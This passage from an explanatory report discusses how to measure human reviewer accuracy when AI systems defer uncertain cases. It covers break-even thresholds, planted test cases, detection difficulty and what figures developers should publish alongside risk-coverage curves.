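The difference between the systems is 27 points if reviewers are right 80% of the time and less than 2 points if they are always right. The headline comparison therefore depends heavily on reviewer accuracy, which nobody measured. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, nine of the 16 systems reached the target only by sending them every case.

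Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may do worse on the cases a system selects, and they report a break-even accuracy for each threshold. With the thresholds chosen under the 90% assumption, reviewers must be right on at least 80.5% of GPT-5.4's deferred cases and 67.7% of Sonnet 5's to meet the target. If they were right on only 75%, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target but GPT-5.4 would not.

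A hospital could test this with its own clinicians. If they were right on 85% of 290 deferred cases, the 95% lower bound would be about 81%, just enough for GPT-5.4. Chatrath and colleagues recommend using this lower bound instead of the measured average, which may be too high by chance.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI that flags possible mistakes in US food assistance payments, and its results also depend on the assumed accuracy of reviewers. If reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the error target, compared with 21 if reviewers corrected all of them. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised these numbers to 24 and 27, because people could then find errors the AI had missed.

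### Testing reviewers with planted cases

A random sample doesn't work well when serious errors are rare. If one deferred application in 1,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 290 will probably contain none. The operator can instead plant cases with known answers in the reviewers' normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test, in which AI companies would report the share of planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor people catch.

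The best place to plant cases is at the start of the process, before the model decides which ones to defer. Suppose a bank plants 200 fraudulent applications. The model decides 120 and misses 12. It defers the other 80 to reviewers, who miss 20, or 25%. The team as a whole misses 32 of the 200, or 16%. If the bank had put all 200 straight into the reviewers' queue, the reviewers would probably have missed a smaller share, because many of the frauds would have been easy.

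Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. All seven errors that every system missed were ones Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

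The detection rate also depends on how hard the planted errors are to find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest AI systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest planted errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. A single detection rate therefore means little unless the operator also reports how hard the errors were. These studies tested AI systems, but the same applies to tests of people.

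An operator who plants only errors can measure how many the reviewers miss, but not how many false alarms they raise. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) estimated them separately for an AI tool that checks research papers, by having people judge the problems the tool reported in 60 published papers. To measure both in human reviewers, the operator should also plant correct cases.

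The number of planted cases should stay small, because people find more targets when targets are common. If reviewers normally see 10 frauds a week, adding 10 more doubles the rate and may make them look better than they are. Adding one a week would change little, but it would take more than five years to collect 290 results. Five a week would take just over a year.

### What to publish beside the curve

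A developer who publishes a risk-coverage curve should also publish the figures in the next table. The right-hand column gives values for the hospital example, with checks on 940 kept and 740 deferred scans. The margins are for 95% confidence, and the last row assumes the hospital wants a team error of at most 8%.

| Figure | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Share of cases deferred, and share of those that people really reviewed | 30%, all reviewed |
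| Model's error rate on kept cases, from a random sample | 4% ± 1.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate on deferred cases, in normal work | 15% ± 2.6 points |
| Model's error rate on the same deferred cases | 20% ± 2.9 points |
| Value of review | 5 ± 3.1 points |
| Team error | 7.3% ± 1.2 points |
| Error rate if the model decided every case | 8.8% |
| Highest reviewer error rate that still meets the target | 17.3% |

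The developer should also explain who the reviewers were, how many there were and how the correct answers were established. Where the harms differ, it should report missed harms and false alarms separately, and do the same for results from different groups of people. If it assumed the reviewers' accuracy, it should state that in the table.

The same data can produce part of a team error curve. For thresholds that defer fewer cases than the current one, the developer already has both the reviewers' and the model's answers on the cases that would move back to the model. For thresholds that defer more, reviewers would first have to decide a sample of the cases that the model now keeps. Both parts of the curve are valid only if reviewers' accuracy doesn't change with their workload, so the developer should measure the team's error again after changing the threshold.
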